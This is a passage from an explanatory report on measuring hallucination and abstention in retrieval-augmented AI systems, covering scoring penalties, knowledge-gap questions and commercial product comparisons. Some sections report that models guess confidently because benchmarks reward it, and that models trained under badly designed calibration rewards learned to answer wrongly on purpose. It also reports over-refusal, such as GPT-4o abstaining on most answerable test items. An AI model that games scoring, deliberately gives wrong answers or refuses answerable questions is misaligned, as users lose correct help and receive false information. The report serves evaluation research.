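This is roughly what happened in *PrismRAG* (2025), which presents a training method to help models ignore distracting passages. On CRAG, accuracy rose from 59.1 to 62.1 per cent and the misinformation rate fell from 24.9 to 22.9 per cent. The value of *g* hardly changed, going from 61 to 60 per cent. The accuracy figures alone would have been enough to tell which version was wrong less often.

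But *g* often changes, and retrieval is one cause. For GPT-4 Turbo on CRAG, *g* rose from 20 to 44 per cent with the five web pages, so the misinformation rate rose despite a small gain in accuracy. The effect of retrieval also differs between models. When Wang and colleagues added image and web search to GPT-5 Mini, its accuracy rose from 37.4 to 48.7 per cent and its misinformation rate fell from 19 to 17.2 per cent. With the same additions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 36.6 to 49.9 per cent, but its misinformation rate also rose, from 25.4 to 27.5 per cent. The accuracy gains were similar, so a developer could not have used them to work out which model now gave more false answers than before.

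Larger models do not reliably have a lower *g*. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose with model size, but the "hallucination rate" did not consistently fall. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives more recent results on that benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate". These tests don't involve retrieved documents, but they suggest that knowing more and guessing less are partly separate abilities.

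Accuracy is therefore a fair guide when a developer compares two versions of a system and has reason to think that one is as ready to abstain as the other. After a change to the prompt, the search step or the training, the developer would have to measure the abstention rate to check this, and could then use the identity to calculate the misinformation rate anyway.

### Is accuracy among attempted answers enough?

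Another option is to report accuracy among attempted answers, which penalises a system for guessing badly and is useful to a person who has already received an answer. However, it doesn't show how many answers people receive. Suppose two assistants are each right in 80 per cent of the answers they attempt. If one attempts 90 per cent of questions and the other 10 per cent, their misinformation rates are 18 and 2 per cent. In the *CRAG-MM* results, the KDD Cup winner was wrong in 25 per cent of its attempted answers and the GPT-5-based product in 33 per cent. Despite this modest difference, the product gave three times as many wrong answers overall because it attempted far more questions.

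Combining overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions still does not measure how often a model gives wrong answers. Wei and colleagues, who created SimpleQA, discuss an F-score that is the harmonic mean of the two. A model that answers every question and gets 30 per cent right has an F-score of 30 per cent. So does a model that is right in 80 per cent of its attempted answers and gets about 19 per cent of all questions right. Yet the first model answers 70 per cent of all questions wrongly, and the second about 5 per cent.

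Systems also choose which questions to attempt, and a cautious system may attempt only the easy ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests models with a shared search tool, reports that Claude models appear to favour accuracy on attempted questions over overall accuracy. High accuracy on attempted questions can therefore reflect better knowledge, better judgement about when to answer, or just a higher threshold for answering.

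When systems have the same coverage, meaning they attempt the same share of questions, accuracy among attempted answers is enough to rank them by misinformation rate. Joren and colleagues compared two methods for deciding when a model should abstain, varying the threshold so that they could compare the methods at each level of coverage. One method used only the model's confidence in its answer, and the other also checked whether the passages contained enough information. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require several facts, the combined method was more than 5 points more accurate at about 70 per cent coverage. At that coverage, a 5-point gain means 3.5 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions.

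### Systems that must always answer

Some systems cannot abstain. Software that sorts employees' requests into "leave", "pay" or "other" has to choose one for every request. If its accuracy is 90 per cent, its misinformation rate is 10 per cent, so reporting both adds nothing. Accuracy also nearly determines the misinformation rate of a system that rarely abstains. ChatGPT Plus abstained on only 1.9 per cent of the CRAG questions, so its accuracy of 73.1 per cent implied a misinformation rate between 25 and 26.9 per cent.

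An evaluator can calculate the misinformation rate as 100 minus accuracy only after checking that the system always answers. A model instructed to always answer may still decline. Some tests count these abstentions as errors, in which case the calculation overstates the misinformation rate.

Most RAG systems can abstain, and their developers decide whether they do. If a system never abstains, its misinformation rate can be calculated from its accuracy, but accuracy does not show how many of the errors were avoidable. The Qwen model trained to imitate reference answers always answered, so its 48.8 per cent accuracy meant it was wrong on the other 51.2 per cent of questions. Comparing this model with the *TruthRL* version, which gave slightly more right answers and a third as many wrong ones, showed that most of those errors could have been abstentions.

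## How heavily should a wrong answer be penalised?

If a test gives zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions, a system can only gain by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. Evaluators can remove the incentive by deducting points for wrong answers. The size of the deduction, the penalty *k*, determines how sure a system should be before it answers and can change which of two systems scores higher.

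### Why guessing pays when errors cost nothing

Suppose the search step finds nothing about parental leave, and the model's best guess, 80 days, has a one-in-ten chance of being right. If evaluators count only correct answers, the guess scores a tenth of a point on average and "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally (Observation 1) that abstaining is never a model's best response if a correct reply scores 1 point and any other reply scores 0, whatever answer the model thinks is likely. This is because at least one of the possible answers must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero.

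Observation 1 also applies to RAG systems. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but the incentive to guess returns whenever the search does not find a clear answer. Better search would make such cases rarer without eliminating them. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

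They also reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards to see how common this kind of scoring is. Nine give no credit for abstaining, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. A reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, whereas a "fair" reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an abstention may score lower than a hallucination. The selection dates from mid-2025 and includes no RAG tests, but developers use benchmarks like these to compare the models that RAG systems run on.

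A company can unintentionally create a similar incentive to guess in its own RAG test. *Evaluating Quality of Answers for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Garcia Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-point scale for an assistant at the payment company Visa. A hallucinated answer gets 1, an honest "I can't answer" gets 2, a relevant answer with notable inaccuracies gets 3, an acceptable answer gets 4 and a fully correct answer gets 5. The researchers gave hallucinations the lowest grade because they can do serious harm. But if a guess will earn either a 4 or a 1, its expected grade is higher than an abstention's whenever the chance of a 4 is above one in three. The researchers then convert the grades to "accept" (4 or 5) and "reject" (1 to 3), which puts honest abstentions and hallucinations in the same category.

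Observation 1 shows which behaviour earns the most points, but not how much the choice of tests has affected real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Training experiments provide stronger evidence that scoring affects behaviour. In *TruthRL*, for example, rewarding only accuracy almost eliminated abstentions.

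Accuracy can also mislead people choosing between finished models. When Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent of questions correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly. o4-mini is more accurate, but a penalty of just 0.1 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. When the researchers told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2, so its lower accuracy in the original test was due to caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

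### The break-even point

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and an abstention earns 0, so the expected score from answering is:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Answering pays only if this is above zero, which means that:

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

| Penalty (*k*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for an answer that is 70% likely to be right |
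|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

The first version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for the 75 per cent threshold as 2. The formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67 per cent.

Evaluators can set the same thresholds by awarding points for abstentions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3.

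Some human exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. A small penalty deters only blind guessing. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20 per cent of the time, so a penalty of 0.25 makes the average score from guessing zero. A candidate who can rule out even one option should still guess.

The threshold is useful only if the system can accurately estimate its chance of being right. If it estimates 90 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent, then with a penalty of 3 it will answer and lose 0.6 points on average. A penalised score therefore depends on both how well a system finds answers and how well it detects when it has failed to find one.

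### How the penalty changes the CRAG ranking

Yang and colleagues call their overall score on CRAG "truthfulness". It is the average of the points for each answer, with a penalty of 1. Other penalties give different scores for the five commercial products they tested in 2024. Each figure below is the percentage of perfect answers, plus half the percentage of acceptable ones, minus *k* times the percentage of wrong ones:

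| Product | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 68.5 | 50.6 | 32.7 | −3.2 | −92.7 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 66.5 | 41.5 | 16.5 | −33.6 | −158.6 |
| Gemini Advanced | 65.9 | 49.3 | 32.7 | −0.6 | −83.6 |
| Perplexity.ai | 60.2 | 34.9 | 9.6 | −41.0 | −167.5 |
| Meta's smart-glasses assistant | 57.4 | 41.4 | 25.4 | −6.7 | −86.7 |

The ranking of the assistants changes with the penalty, even though the answers and grades stay the same. Copilot Pro leads when there is no penalty for wrong answers, ties with Gemini Advanced at a penalty of 2 and falls behind it at higher penalties. ChatGPT Plus drops from second place to fourth because it answered a quarter of the questions wrongly. Meta's assistant moves from last place to third at a penalty of 4, and to second at 9.

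At a penalty of 4, every product has a negative score, so a system that replied "I don't know" to every question would outscore them all. The products might still be useful to someone who weighs wrong answers this heavily, because their instructions did not mention such a penalty. With different instructions, they might have abstained on their weakest answers.

A system's score reaches zero when *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, equals the number of right answers it gives for each wrong one. The company's assistant gives 680 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so using it is better than never answering as long as a wrong answer does less than 6.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

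The penalty can also determine whether retrieval appears to help. On CRAG, GPT-4 Turbo had a truthfulness score of 20 without documents, 7.7 with five web pages and 13.5 with up to 50 pages and the databases. The setup with the most documents scores highest of the three when wrong answers carry no penalty, but the setup without documents scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.6 points per wrong answer.

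### Two rates in one number

Jackson and colleagues also set the penalty at 1 in their Omniscience Index, the main score of the AA-Omniscience benchmark. The index is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. Partially correct answers and abstentions count as 0. A model therefore scores 0 if it gets half the questions right and half wrong, or if it abstains on all of them.

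Most models scored below zero when the benchmark launched, so Jackson and colleagues note that a model that always abstained would have come fourth out of 36. They consider this a minor problem in practice, since the most cautious model they tested still attempted 42 per cent of the questions. But a high rank on such a test does not guarantee that a model gives many useful answers.

The same difficulty arises at more ordinary scores. The company's assistant gets 68 per cent of answers right and 10 per cent wrong, so it scores 58 with a penalty of 1. A system with 58 per cent right and none wrong would also score 58, as would one with 79 per cent right and 21 per cent wrong. A manager who saw only the score could not tell whether none of the replies to staff would be false or about one in five. With a penalty of 4, the three systems would score 28, 58 and −5 respectively.

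If evaluators publish both accuracy and the combined score, readers can calculate the misinformation rate by subtracting the score from the accuracy and dividing by *k*. For example, Claude 4.1 Opus, the top model at the launch of AA-Omniscience, had an accuracy of 36 per cent and an index score of 4.8, so it answered about 31 per cent of the questions wrongly. Publishing accuracy and the misinformation rate is simpler and also lets readers apply their own penalty.

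### Who should choose the penalty?

An organisation that deploys a RAG system can estimate *k* from the consequences of the system's answers. Suppose each right answer about leave saves the HR department ten minutes, and each wrong one takes forty minutes to sort out. The penalty *k* is then 4, and the assistant should answer only when it is at least 80 per cent likely to be right. At that penalty, the company's assistant scores 28. If it abstained on the 60 knowledge-gap questions it answered wrongly, it would score 52.

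A penalty based only on HR staff hours would probably be too low, however. The department saves time on every question it does not have to answer, while much of the harm from a wrong answer falls on the employee, who may take unauthorised leave because of it. An organisation could also reasonably set different penalties for different kinds of question, because some errors do more harm than others.

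The designers of a public benchmark don't know who will rely on the answers, so they cannot set a penalty in this way. Kalai and colleagues give the example of elevator capacity limits, where a false answer does much more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. They note that OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not quantify the differences. They propose testing models at several penalties.

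Many evaluators instead use a penalty of 1, as in CRAG, AA-Omniscience and the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. This is simple, but it makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Few employees would book a holiday on the advice of an assistant that was 51 per cent sure, so a penalty of 4 or more is easier to defend for questions like these.

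### Stating the penalty in the prompt

If evaluators apply a penalty only when scoring, it can change which model wins but not the answers the models give on that test. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue for "open rubrics", in which the prompt states how many points right answers, wrong answers and abstentions earn. They compare this to an exam where candidates know beforehand whether wrong answers lose marks. Under a hidden penalty, a model that often abstains does better when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains does better when it is low. When the prompt states the penalty, one model can in principle do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains.

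They tested the idea on SimpleQA with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, then checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the score without this check and the second is the score with it, in points per hundred questions:

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | *k* = 1, not stated | *k* = 1, stated in the prompt |
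|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. Yet it cut wrong answers by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two-thirds for the other three. GPT-5's misinformation rate, for instance, fell from 44 to 14 per cent. Scoring with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers was enough to favour the check, which then improved every score whether or not the prompt stated the penalty.

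Even without the check, stating the penalty helped by making the models more cautious. GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But the models were still not cautious enough when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9. Without the check, all four had negative scores at those penalties, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

Kalai and colleagues also report a gain with open rubrics and no penalty. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so in this case they replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gain therefore shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, not that a test without penalties can favour abstention.

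The main objection to open rubrics is that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions points but keep guessing otherwise. A test with a hidden penalty could also measure whether a model can work out which errors are serious. The objection is weaker for a RAG system, because its developer writes the instructions that accompany each question. A company can include the penalty in those instructions and test the assistant with the same wording it will receive in deployment.

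In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how best to word such instructions. Their prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70 per cent. It also asks the model to state its confidence and adds a few principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. They tested it without retrieved documents on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known facts. GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 97 to 56 per cent, its misinformation rate from about 52 to 20 per cent, and its accuracy from about 45 to 36 per cent.

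The prompt made GPT-5 mini much safer, but the model still answered too often given the scoring. It earned about 34 points per hundred questions, and would have earned 40 by always abstaining. With a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it earned about 45. But that instruction is unreliable, because it led a small Llama model to abstain on 99.8 per cent of the questions. Zong and colleagues found that the points for abstaining had the strongest effect of the three parts of their prompt, and that asking for a confidence level helped prevent needless abstentions.

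### Training with a penalty

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *TruthRL* used a penalty of 1 and greatly reduced wrong answers on CRAG. But such training can also teach a model to abstain on everything, as Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*.

They demonstrated the problem with a small program that had to find its way through a maze. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, reaching an easier, safe square earned less, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing. When the safe square was worth 0.3 points or more, two standard training methods soon produced a program that always went there. When it was worth 0.1, one of the methods produced a program that almost never did. Training reinforces whatever the program does successfully, so once the program almost always chooses the safe square, it reaches the goal too rarely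 for training to reinforce doing so.

GracefulRL trains a model to maximise a weighted sum of two logarithms, one of the probability of success and the other of the probability of avoiding an error, instead of its average score. A logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so when a model has almost stopped succeeding, training pushes it strongly towards attempting answers again. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting lowered the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

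Wrong answers fell very sharply, but mostly because the model abstained more. The original version was right at most 20.9 per cent of the time, so the cautious one was right at most 17.8 per cent of the time and abstained on at least 73 per cent of the problems. The cautious setting gives an abstention 0.8 points, which is equivalent to a penalty of 4 and a confidence threshold of 80 per cent. At most two-thirds of the answers it attempted were right, so even this model guessed more than that penalty would justify. It is also uncertain how well the method would work on questions that depend on retrieved documents.

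A different approach is to train a model to state its confidence, so that each user can decide which answers to trust. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this needs a carefully chosen reward. Under one common rule, the Brier score, a model loses the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and states that confidence, loses 0.24 points on average. It would lose nothing if it deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated zero confidence, so the rule favours that over an honest attempt.

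Adding 1 point for each right answer solves the problem. The honest attempt then earns 0.36 points on average, while the deliberate error still earns nothing. Tan and colleagues prove that combining the penalties of Kalai and colleagues across many thresholds can produce a family of safe rewards. A model that states 80 per cent confidence is in effect answering at every threshold up to 80 per cent, so a wrong answer incurs all of those penalties. In Tan and colleagues' training experiments, some models did learn to answer selected questions wrongly under badly designed rewards, while rewards that met their conditions were resistant to this.

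## How is a system tested on questions its documents cannot answer?

Evaluators test whether a system abstains when it should by asking it knowledge-gap questions, which they know the documents don't answer. For example, if the handbook never mentions sabbaticals, the company can ask its assistant how long a sabbatical may last. Any figure in the reply must come from parametric memory or from a passage about something else. In the earlier example, knowledge-gap questions made up only a fifth of the company's test questions but produced 60 of the assistant's 100 wrong answers.

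### Building and checking the questions

Showing that documents lack an answer is harder than showing that they contain one, because a single overlooked sentence can make the question answerable. One solution is to start with a question the documents answer, then remove the answer. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) presents software that automates this. Applied to the handbook, the software would have a language model split the text into single facts and write a question and answer for each. It would then discard questions that closely resemble others in wording or meaning, so that ideally each fact appears in only one question-and-answer pair. Finally, it would ask how many days of parental leave staff get, and let the assistant search every pair except the one that contains the answer.

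The filter does not guarantee that the question is unanswerable, though. If another pair says that parental leave is twice as long as the 40 days of carer's leave, the assistant can still work out the answer.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoids this problem by generating the documents too. A program fills a database with people, organisations and other details, then uses templates to turn them into documents. Some questions ask about an entity that appears in none of the documents, and others about a detail that a particular document omits. Because everything in the documents comes from the database, Roig knows exactly what is missing. However, template documents are tidier than most companies' files.

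A fact can also be missing because it is too recent. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test based on a video game, takes its knowledge-gap questions from pages written after its document collection's cutoff date. A new page may repeat an old fact, so a separate model checks whether the ten best-matching passages in the collection answer each question. It found no question that those passages answered, but this check would miss an answer in a lower-ranked passage.

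### Why answerable questions must be included

A system that replied "I don't know" to everything would score perfectly on knowledge-gap questions. Evaluators therefore mix them with answerable questions and report results for both. *DeclineCraft* has 300 knowledge-gap questions and 700 answerable ones. Arora and colleagues tested their GracefulRL training method on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets that each contain both kinds.

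The answerable and unanswerable questions should also look alike. If every unanswerable question were long and oddly worded, a model could learn to abstain on such questions without checking the documents. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 594 questions of each kind. The researchers used software to find answerable questions similar in meaning to the unanswerable ones, then kept those of similar length.

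Results on the two sets can differ widely. Roig tested 35 open-weight models with the documents placed directly in the prompt. Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B had almost the same overall accuracy (89.8 and 89.3 per cent), but they invented answers to 14.9 and 22.8 per cent of the knowledge-gap questions. The lowest rate of invented answers for any model was 1.19 per cent, with about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text. With 200,000 tokens, the rate was above 10 per cent for all 11 models that could take that much text. A developer who tests an assistant on a short extract from the handbook may therefore underestimate how often it will invent answers when given the whole archive.

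In a RAG test, a model may be unable to answer a question labelled "answerable" because the search step didn't find the answer. In *DeclineCraft*, the standard search put the relevant passage among the five it gave the model for 91 per cent of the answerable questions. For the other 63 or so, abstaining is a sensible response to the passages the model received, but the user still doesn't get an answer that the documents contain. It makes sense to count these abstentions against the whole system but not against the model.

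### A comparison of three commercial products

Do Rosario and colleagues used knowledge-gap questions in August 2026 to compare three RAG products: CustomGPT.ai running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's file search with GPT-5.4, and Google's File Search with Gemini 3 Flash. They also tested GPT-5.4 without documents. All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and collected one web document for each. They gave the same 1,000 documents to every product and asked each question three times. When they checked the documents, they found 18 that did not state the required fact. They kept the questions for those documents as knowledge-gap questions, which gave 54 trials per product.

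The misinformation rates below follow from the accuracy and abstention rates:

| System | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Misinformation rate | Knowledge-gap trials answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 98.1% (53 of 54) |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 22.2% (12 of 54) |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 16.7% (9 of 54) |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 55.4% | Not applicable |

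Retrieval made by far the largest difference. GPT-5.4 gave wrong answers to more than half the questions on its own, but to fewer than 2 per cent as part of OpenAI's product. The conditions were favourable to retrieval because the researchers had collected a document for each question, and nearly all the documents contained the answer. In the CRAG tests, where the web pages were less reliable, retrieval more than doubled GPT-4 Turbo's misinformation rate.

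The products' attempted answers were also right at similar rates, 97 to 98 per cent. But when the documents had no answer, Gemini almost always replied anyway, while the other two usually abstained.

#### What caused the errors

For two of the products, Do Rosario and colleagues could check whether the search had returned anything. Outside the knowledge-gap questions, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini gave 70, out of about 2,900 trials each. The search had returned sources for 98 per cent of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and 100 per cent of Gemini's. The researchers conclude that the search usually returned passages that did not settle the question, and the model answered anyway. However, their data show only that there were sources, not what was in them, so some passages may have contained the right answer and the model may have misread them.

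CustomGPT.ai also abstained 289 times on questions that the documents did answer, or about one in ten. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no sources. The model was cautious, but weak search would have left users without answers. In the other 31 cases, it had sources and still abstained.

#### How far to trust the comparison

All three researchers disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai. They released the answers and grades so that others can recalculate the results, and their own product did not come first. The products also received different instructions. The researchers prompted the OpenAI and Gemini products to rely on the documents and explained how to decline. CustomGPT.ai's platform did not accept a separate instruction with each question, and the researchers later found that its standing instructions didn't mention declining. One would expect this to make CustomGPT.ai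 abstain less, but it abstained the most.

The small number of knowledge-gap questions is a more serious limitation. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the share answered are 90 to 100 per cent for Gemini, 13 to 35 for OpenAI and 9 to 29 for CustomGPT.ai. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 54 trials are repeats of only 18 questions. Gemini's result is clearly different from the other two, but the data cannot show whether CustomGPT.ai or OpenAI's product is more careful, because their results differ by only one question.

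### Should a correct answer from memory count as an error?

On knowledge-gap questions, 33 of Gemini's 53 answers were correct, as were 6 of OpenAI's 12 and 6 of CustomGPT.ai's 9. Do Rosario and colleagues still scored these correct answers as violations, with the same penalty as false ones. They argue that buyers expect a RAG product to answer from the documents or say that it can't.

This choice affects the ranking. Each pair below gives the published score, then the score if correct answers from memory count as correct, both in points per hundred questions. As before, *k* is the penalty for a wrong answer.

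| Product | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 92.5 → 92.9 | 90.4 → 91.0 | 86.2 → 87.2 | 75.7 → 77.7 |
| Gemini | 91.6 → 93.8 | 87.5 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 84.8 | 58.8 → 69.8 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 84.0 → 84.4 | 81.5 → 82.1 | 76.7 → 77.7 | 64.5 → 66.5 |

In the published scores, OpenAI's product leads at every penalty, and Gemini falls from second to third at a penalty of 9. If true answers count as true, Gemini leads at a penalty of 1, is almost level with OpenAI at 2, and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai at every penalty. Even in the published scores, only OpenAI's lead over CustomGPT.ai was statistically significant at a penalty of 4.

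Answers from memory are worth discouraging. Across the three products, 29 of the 74 answers to knowledge-gap questions (39 per cent) were false, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of all attempted answers. Users cannot easily tell which answers came from memory, so they may trust all of them equally. The questions were about public facts, which a model may well have seen in training. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines to answer would invent many more answers about contracts or medical records, but they did not test this.

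Foo and colleagues provide some evidence for that prediction. They used their method to test GPT-4o on 331 questions about Singapore's immigration, pension, health insurance and driving rules, each time removing the pair with the answer. One prompt asked the model to cite sources and point out when it found nothing relevant. A stricter one told it to rely only on the material provided and otherwise abstain. The last column is calculated from their rates of abstention and of at least partly correct answers:

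| Prompt | Material provided | Abstained | Answered mostly incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.8% | 74.6% |
| Basic | All other pairs | 26.6% | 54.1% |
| Basic | Five most similar pairs | 40.2% | 42.0% |
| Strict | All other pairs | 49.2% | 38.1% |
| Strict | Five most similar pairs | 60.7% | 26.3% |

At least two-thirds of GPT-4o's attempts were mostly incorrect, even though government rules are public. The stricter prompt helped considerably, but the model still answered about 40 per cent of the questions with five pairs and a clear instruction to abstain. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

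A true answer does not misinform anyone, even if the retrieved documents do not support it. Some researchers accept parametric memory, meaning what the model learned in training, as a source. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that answers correctly when the passages and its own knowledge are together sufficient, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. *DeclineCraft* also considers both sources. One of its questions is whether a game's new copper tools accept an enchantment that its iron tools already accept. A guess of "yes" may be right, but the researchers expect the model to abstain because neither the documents nor its training establishes the answer.

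The misinformation rate on the knowledge-gap questions, which counts only false answers, was 37 per cent for Gemini, 11 per cent for OpenAI and 6 per cent for CustomGPT.ai. The share of these questions a system answers is still worth reporting separately, because it indicates how the system might behave with documents the model knows nothing about.

Combining the two figures gives a rough forecast. Suppose a fifth of users' questions fell outside the documents, as in the company's test, instead of fewer than 2 per cent. If the products otherwise performed as they did here, their overall misinformation rates would be about 9 per cent for Gemini, 4 per cent for OpenAI and 3 per cent for CustomGPT.ai. If the documents were private and every answer from memory was wrong, the rates would be about 22, 6 and 5 per cent. These forecasts are very uncertain because they rest on only 18 knowledge-gap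 questions, but they show why a rate measured on well-covered public facts may not apply to a company's own files.

### When the passages do not settle the question

A knowledge-gap question has no answer anywhere in the documents. Perhaps more often, the documents contain the answer but the search returns only part of it. To study this, Joren and colleagues sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages were "sufficient", meaning they contained enough information for a plausible, definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

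Passages can be sufficient even if the answer they contain is false. A page from the old handbook that gives the figure as "60 days" is sufficient for the parental leave question, although the current figure is 80. This means a language model can label the passages without a reference answer, so a company could run the same check on live questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples.

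The passages were often insufficient. In Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, the labeller marked the passages insufficient for 55.4 per cent of questions. When passages were insufficient, models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining, but they also answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly, depending on the model and dataset.

The researchers looked at examples to find out why. In many cases, the models had learned the answer in training. In others, they combined partial information from a passage with something they had learned. A passage might list the actresses in a film, and the model would supply the role one of them had played on television. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. In some cases, the labeller or the grader had made a mistake.

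If the system always abstained when the passages were insufficient, it would withhold many correct answers along with the false ones. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence. This made Gemini 1.5 Pro more accurate on HotpotQA, but for Gemma 27B on Musique, adding the label was no better than using confidence alone. A hospital could set such a system to abstain at a lower predicted risk of error than a film website would. The researchers also trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but those models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

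### Abstaining too much and too little

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) creates unanswerable questions by changing answerable ones. One question asks when the East India Company took control of India, and the passage gives a date. In the altered version, the question says only "the company", and the passage also mentions the Dutch East India Company, so the model can't tell which one the user means. Other changes remove a necessary fact, add a contradiction or introduce a false premise. The researchers wrote 176 instructions for making these changes, at three levels of severity.

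At the lowest level, the change is only a distraction, and the model should still answer. At the other two levels, the model should abstain and give the right reason. Each set began with 100 questions that leading models could answer in their original form, so failures are more likely to be due to the alterations than to the difficulty of the questions. The researchers kept an altered question only if all four language models that checked it approved it. A human expert then accepted 93.1 per cent of a sample from the single-passage test and 88.3 per cent of a sample from the multi-document test.

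On the single-passage test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3 per cent of the questions on which it should have abstained, but it also abstained on more than 60 per cent of those it should have answered. A test with only unanswerable questions would have missed the second kind of error and made GPT-4o look excellent. Models that made fewer errors of the first kind tended to make more of the second (a correlation of −0.78). The questions were deliberately confusing, so GPT-4o would probably abstain much less often on ordinary ones.

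When a necessary fact was missing, models still answered 11.5 per cent of the time on average in the single-passage test and 56.9 per cent of the time in the multi-document test. The two tests use different source questions, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference. The researchers tested the effect of more computing time for reasoning only on Claude 4 Sonnet. The rate at which it correctly abstained and gave the right reason rose by less than one percentage point.

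Unnecessary abstention is often called over-refusal, but the term's meaning depends on what the system is allowed to use. In *RefusalBench*, it means abstaining when the passage contains the answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues use it for abstaining on a question that the model could have answered from memory. They first asked small open models each question repeatedly without documents to find out which ones the models could answer, then asked again with ten passages added.

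Without documents, Qwen 2.5 7B never abstained on questions it could answer from its training. With ten irrelevant passages, it abstained on 35.5 per cent of those questions. When one of the ten passages was relevant, the rate was zero again. About half of the model's abstentions with irrelevant passages were on questions it could answer, so the passages did not simply make it better at identifying the ones it could not.

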